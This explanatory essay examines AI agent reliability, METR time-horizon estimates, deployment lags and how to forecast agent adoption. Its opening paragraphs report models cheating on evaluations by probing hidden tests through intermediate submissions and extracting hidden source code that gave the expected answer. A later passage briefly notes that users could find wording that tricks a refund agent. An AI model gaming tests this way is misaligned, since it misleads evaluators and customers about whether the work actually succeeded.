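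Some apparent successes come from cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

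The problem affects more than one model. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If 50 runs out of 100 seem to succeed and 16% of those are illegitimate, the real success rate is 42%. METR's reviewers look for cheating, but a customer may be less likely to notice it, because a program that passes its tests by exploiting them looks finished.

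METR also chooses tasks that a computer can mark, which favours the agents. In its merge study, many code changes that passed the tests weren't good enough for the projects' maintainers. According to the January note, an earlier follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Work that depends on judgement is harder to score, but METR has begun to include it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two results from the November update. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research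 organisation. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. These results show poor quality more than inconsistency, but a company that wants to hand over the work needs it done both well and consistently.

### How companies use agents anyway

Companies use agents despite these weaknesses, mostly by giving them short tasks and checking the results. *Measuring Agents in Production* is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. In the 86 survey responses about systems in production or a pilot, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

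This limit makes sense because errors compound. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, independently, and never repairs its mistakes. It then completes a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. If a person checks the work after every ten steps, each block is correct 90% of the time, and about one of the ten blocks has to be redone. The company pays for ten checks, but one early mistake no longer ruins the whole job.

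The teams also chose uses in which mistakes and delays were tolerable. Companies' own employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and several teams said they had started with their own staff because errors did less harm there and more people could watch for them. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. One agent prepared insurance approval requests for doctors, and another helped engineers sort through software incidents. Even agents that served outside customers usually assisted an expert who made the final check.

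People did most of the evaluation for 74% of the systems, and 75% of the teams had no formal benchmark, partly because suitable ones are scarce and hard to build. Many teams tested changes by comparing two versions with real users or by asking experts. Practitioners were still fairly satisfied, and 83% of those who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent.

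That figure probably makes agents in general look better than they are, because the study deliberately sought systems that had reached at least a pilot and excluded teams that had abandoned their agents. Many respondents also came from the researchers' own professional networks, and not everyone answered every question. The teams mostly used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so the ten-step limit may already be out of date, particularly for programming.

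A better model doesn't automatically let a team relax its controls, though. Some of the teams had tuned their instructions and tests so closely to one model that its successor broke the agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one.

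## What the record implies for forecasts of agent deployment

Because companies still check so much of their agents' work, people can easily disagree about whether an agent already "does" a job such as customer service. One person may mean that an agent has settled a complaint in a demonstration, while another may mean that most companies no longer employ anyone to settle complaints. These events can be more than ten years apart. A forecast is easier to make, and to score later, if it gives separate dates for a convincing demonstration, adequate reliability, integration and wide use.

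### Four dates instead of one

Each forecast date needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. For an agent that handles refunds, adequate reliability could mean that it correctly settles 95% of all requests at a typical shop, with requests passed to staff counted as failures. Integration could mean that a new shop can connect the agent within a month. Wide use could mean that agents settle a quarter of all refund requests in a country.

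The table gives rough dates for the products in earlier sections. The last column is the number of years from the demonstration to adequate reliability.

| Product | Convincing demonstration | Reliable enough | Integration | Wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2014, a faultless private ride | October 2020, in one suburban area | City by city | 14 cities by September 2026 | 6 |
| Tesla's robotaxi | 2016, a film | 2026, in Austin | Under way | Not yet | 10 |
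| Google's eye software | 2019, on stored photographs | 2020 for accuracy, though many photographs still got no reading in 2025 | Clinic by clinic | Over 600,000 people screened in one Indian state by 2025 | 1 |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 2018, Epic's own tests | 2022, second version | Already inside the records software | Hundreds of hospitals, many before the second version | 4 |
| Drive-through ordering | 2021, McDonald's trial | 2026, about as accurate as staff | Menu by menu | 6% of restaurants use AI for orders | 5 |
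| New Siri | June 2024 | September 2026, as a beta | Some apps still missing | Too early to tell | 2 |
| Coding agents | March 2024, Devin | About the end of 2025 | Little needed | 2026, mainly at AI companies | 2 |
| Watson for Oncology | 2011, a quiz show | Never shown | Often by hand | 230 hospitals by 2018 | None |
| Instant Checkout | September 2025 | Unknown | Unfinished in March 2026 | Never | None |

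The median of the seven lags is four years, but they range from one year to ten, and most of the dates are debatable. Counting from the 2007 Urban Challenge would more than double Waymo's lag, to 13 years. Early tests of Siri AI suggest that it still isn't reliable at searching people's messages, so its lag may not be over. The median is also too short because it leaves out companies that gave up, such as Uber and Argo AI. In addition, the products are in the table because they are famous. The lags therefore justify a wide range in a forecast for a new agent, with almost no confidence that its lag will fall near the middle of that range.

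The steps don't always happen in the same order, either. Hospitals bought Watson for Oncology and Epic's first sepsis model before independent researchers had shown that they worked well. Sales are weak evidence of reliability when customers can't see the failures.

Separate dates also make it easier to work out how much a better model would help. Suppose reliability takes two years, integration one year after that, and wide use another three. If models improved twice as fast, wide use would come after five years instead of six. A company that did the integration work while waiting for the model to improve would also save a year, without any faster progress in AI.

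### The march of nines

Karpathy's rule for the reliability lag comes from his years at Tesla. In Patel's interview he calls progress on self-driving a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. If a nine takes T months, then raising the success rate from p to q takes

T × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Going from 90% to 99.9% therefore takes 2T. When a demonstration works 90% of the time, a third of the work is done if the job needs 99.9% reliability, and a fifth if it needs 99.999%.

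The rule implies that the same amount of work removes fewer and fewer failures. Going from 90% to 99% reliability removes nine failures from every hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes just as much work and removes less than one. Later gains could still take less time, because a company can hire more engineers or have AI do some of the engineering. The rule is one engineer's summary of experience, mostly with one product.

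### Extrapolating from task length

The other model starts from METR's curve, in which an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). METR gives the general formula for the length of task that an agent completes with probability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The latest model in METR's data file, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April, had horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Since (17.4/3.1)^β must equal 4, β is about 0.80. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table assumes that this rate continues and that β stays the same.

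| Success rate | Length of task in April 2026 | Months until a 17.4-hour task reaches this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9 |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 14 |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 30 |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 45 |

If the best agent in April 2026 completed a task half the time, the best agent around January 2027 would complete it 80% of the time, and the best around October 2028 would complete it 99% of the time. Kinniment and colleagues also reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. If the ratios between the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons haven't changed, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.8 hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

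Recent models provide a check on the step from 50% to 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded at the time that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Eight months later, the best 80% horizon was 186 minutes. Tasks that GPT-5 completed half the time had therefore passed 80% slightly sooner than the table suggests. Nobody can run the same check for 99%, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

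When success is close to certain, the two models are nearly the same. The failure rate is then approximately (t/h)^β, so cutting it tenfold requires a horizon about 18 times as long, which takes just over four doublings, or 15 months. If horizons keep doubling at this rate, reliability gains another nine every 15 months.

Karpathy's rule and METR's model give very different forecasts when success is still low. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents failed to complete without help fell from 77% in March 2026 to 54% in October. That is 0.15 of a nine, where a full nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. If nines kept arriving at that speed, as in Karpathy's rule, the agents would need another six and a half years to reach 99% success. In METR's model, the odds of success (successes per failure) grow by the same factor every month. OpenAI's figures imply that the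 odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, and at that growth rate they would reach 99 to 1 in about two years and eight months. Two data points can't show which projection is right, but Karpathy was describing a product that already worked most of the time, so his rule is probably a poor guide below 90%.

### Why the extrapolation is fragile

The 99% estimates come from a curve that METR fitted mainly to estimate the 50% horizon. If R is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon equal to the 50% horizon divided by R^3.3, so doubling R cuts the 99% horizon to about a tenth. METR's 95% range for the April model's 80% horizon was 1.6 to 6.7 hours. With the 50% horizon held at 17.4 hours, that range alone puts the 99% horizon anywhere from 23 seconds to 44 minutes.

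The shape of the curve matters even more. METR tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, partly because research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. With that cap, no task is short enough for the agent to reach 99.9%. METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which allows many more failures on easy tasks. If it passed through the same two horizons, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a trillionth of a second. The Cauchy curve wasn't among those that best predicted results on unseen tasks, but it shows that curves nearly matching at 50% and 80% can differ widely at higher success rates.

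The 3.4-minute estimate also falls in a range, from two to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. On METR's curve, the April model fails about 1% of the time at 3.4 minutes and 5.5% at 30 minutes. If tasks of these two lengths are about equally hard, the failure rates should be close together, so the true 99% horizon could easily be near 30 minutes or below two. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which would make the speed of progress more predictable than the starting point.

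The speed of progress is uncertain too. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would bring the 99% date forward by more than five months. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time, but couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the 30 months would become more than four years. Progress may also speed up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.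 METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI doing AI research.

The most serious doubt is whether any of these horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about agents inside their own companies. He found 80% horizons 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than the same models' benchmark scores imply. His ratios imply actual horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would mean five doublings, or 18 months of extra delay, but Naam argues that they have grown much more slowly.

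His benchmark figures are estimates from a general index of AI capability, not horizons that METR measured. He also lists the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly affect an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks researchers gave their agents were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Even so, only an enormous error in the index would remove the whole gap, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work.

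### The case for expecting delay

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow deployment even if METR's trend continued. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the main barriers lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. They were therefore puzzled when people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 found their view more convincing. In their view, neither one disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence about how quickly AI will be deployed.

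In one of their examples, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's first "thinking" models, which reason before answering, nearly a year after their release, although switching to them cost users nothing. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to switch to that mode automatically. Institutions can be far slower than users to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

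Their argument fits Instant Checkout well, since a smarter model couldn't have gotten merchants to join. It fits coding agents less well, because developers could adopt them alone and did so within months of the models improving. A better agent can also do some of the integration itself, such as writing the software that connects it to an old database, but it can't change a licensing law or a hospital's approval process.

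Karpathy expects delay for a different reason. In October 2025 he told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year, because they couldn't yet learn continually or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. He admitted that the ten-year estimate was an intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. He had also seen the field attempt agents too early a few times. Researchers had trained software to play Atari games, and his own project at OpenAI had tried to train software to operate web pages before capable language models existed.

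The best-known forecast of rapid change is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The two groups agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that it might still fail regularly at mundane tasks. So even forecasters who disagree about much else accept that benchmark scores aren't enough to predict when agents will be reliable.

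### The case for expecting speed

Most people who recently forecast AI progress underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

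The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one, which Todd thinks is probably right. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, much as sceptics expect a gap between how AI performs on benchmarks and how it performs at work.

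These results also helped change the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a November post on AI and mathematics, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast is about capability rather than deployment. Mathematics is also close to an ideal case for AI, because a computer can check a proof and a wrong attempt harms nobody, which is true of few jobs. The strongest reason to apply his argument to deployment anyway is that AI able to do research could also speed up the work needed to add each nine of reliability.

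Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues' November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from different tasks.

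### Did forecasts of capability and of use err in different directions?

If people have underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how quickly others would use it, a forecaster could correct for each error separately. The table tests for this pattern in predictions that Todd scored and in more from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming.

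| Prediction | Subject | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Capability | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Capability | 53% by the end of 2025 | Far too low |
| Most forecasters: an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Capability | April 2026 | Too slow |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Capability | Missed | Too fast |
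| Most forecasters: 4% of work tasks AI-assisted by the end of 2025 | Use | 5.7% | Too low |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Use | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Todd: $225 billion annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | Use | Undecided, but Todd thinks it may be too high | Perhaps too high |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | Use | No large effect | Right |
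| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Use | Missed | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Use | Missed; Anthropic itself passed 90% in September 2026 | Too fast |

Whether a forecast is too fast or too slow depends more on who made it than on its subject. Forecasting panels underestimated how quickly capability would improve and, by smaller margins, how quickly use would grow. Chief executives overestimated both, as they had with self-driving cars. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately tracks the loudest predictions, so its four misses out of five settled forecasts are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The one correct forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was about capability.

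Comparing forecasts by the same person reduces this problem. Todd's two clear misses were both capability forecasts that were much too low, while his forecast of AI-assisted work was within his range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but report that he accepts that his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction. *AI 2027* underestimated one measure of use. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

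There is good evidence that people underestimated AI's capability, but their forecasts of its use show no consistent error, partly because "use" covers both assisting workers and replacing them. A task counts as AI-assisted even if a person reads every word of the output, and customers pay for such tools long before anyone would let them work on a database unsupervised. An agent that joins the workforce has to be reliable with little supervision. Forecasts of assistance were too low and forecasts of replacement were too early, as one would expect if checking lets people use AI before it is reliable enough to work with little supervision.

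### A forecaster's checklist

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any proposed agent.

1. How much does a mistake cost, and can anyone undo it? This sets the number of nines. Replit made its agent's mistakes less costly by separating test databases from live ones, without waiting for a better model.
2. How much does it cost to check the work? Automated tests made coding agents useful when they still failed half the time. If checking takes as long as the job, or needs an expert who isn't there, the agent has to be reliable by itself.
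3. Who controls the surrounding systems? Developers could connect a coding agent to their own tools in an afternoon, while OpenAI needed the cooperation of every merchant.
4. Can the operator narrow the operating domain? Waymo could keep its cars off freeways. A Thai clinic couldn't refuse patients whose eyes were hard to photograph.
5. Who chose the evidence? A maker's film of a good run deserves much less weight than results on every case that arrived in a month, including those the agent refused or passed to a person.

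A forecaster can also use these answers to decide which date to adjust. If mistakes are serious or hard to detect, the product will take longer to become reliable enough, and if it has to work with other people's systems, integration will take longer. Limiting the product to a narrow domain makes both dates earlier but also makes the service smaller, so a forecaster who predicts an early date and a large market should check that both predictions are about the same version of the product.

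### An agent for refunds and an agent for tax returns

An online shop wants an agent to settle refund requests, and another company wants to sell an agent that prepares and files people's annual tax returns.

| Question | Refund agent | Tax agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | Usually the price of one order, and the shop can often put it right | Penalties and interest, perhaps years later |
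| Checking | Ordinary software can compare the refund with the order and the payment | Arithmetic is easy to check, but missing income or a wrong judgement may need an expert |
| Surrounding systems | Mostly the shop's own | Tax authorities, employers and banks |
| Narrower domain | Small refunds on recent orders | People with one job and no business |
| Evidence to ask for | Every request from a recent month | A random sample of real returns that independent preparers have also completed |

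Suppose a correctly settled refund saves a shop $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $40. The agent is then worth running unsupervised if it is right more than 89% of the time. If a correct tax return saves the customer a $150 fee and the average mistake costs $3,000, a tax agent needs to be right more than 95% of the time.

If a refund takes a person ten minutes and a tax return two hours, METR's curve for the April 2026 model gives success rates of 97.7% and 85%. The refund agent would already be ready, and the tax agent would be ready around the end of 2026. Dividing the horizon by 33, to match Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI, lowers the rates to 72% and 25% and moves the ready dates to about the end of 2026 for refunds and mid-2028 for tax. These figures all come from software tasks, so they can't be used to predict when either product will be ready. They do show that the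 assumption about messy work affects the results more than anything else in the calculation.

The shop can replace that assumption with a measurement. It can run the agent on last month's requests without letting it pay anyone, and compare its decisions with the staff's. This test would still leave out fraud. Once someone finds wording that gets an undeserved refund, many others may copy it, and a failure that occurred once in 10,000 test requests could soon happen every hour. The loss would stay small if the payment system, rather than the model, limited each customer's refunds. With such a limit, shops could widely use agents for small orders soon after the agents become reliable enough, and the remaining delay would mostly come from connecting agents to old or unusual order systems.

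The tax company has no test as good, because old returns contain undetected mistakes. The tax authority may accept an incorrect return, and an audit may come years later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's summary of METR's update. Tax rules change every year, so good results from one season are weaker evidence for the next, and a product that misses the filing season has to wait for another. The customer usually remains responsible for the return but can't easily check it.

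For several years, these problems will probably limit agents to drafting complicated returns for a professional to review. Agents should be able to file simple returns unsupervised much sooner. But in several countries the tax authority already sends people with simple affairs a prefilled return, so the customers an agent could serve most reliably often have little need for one.
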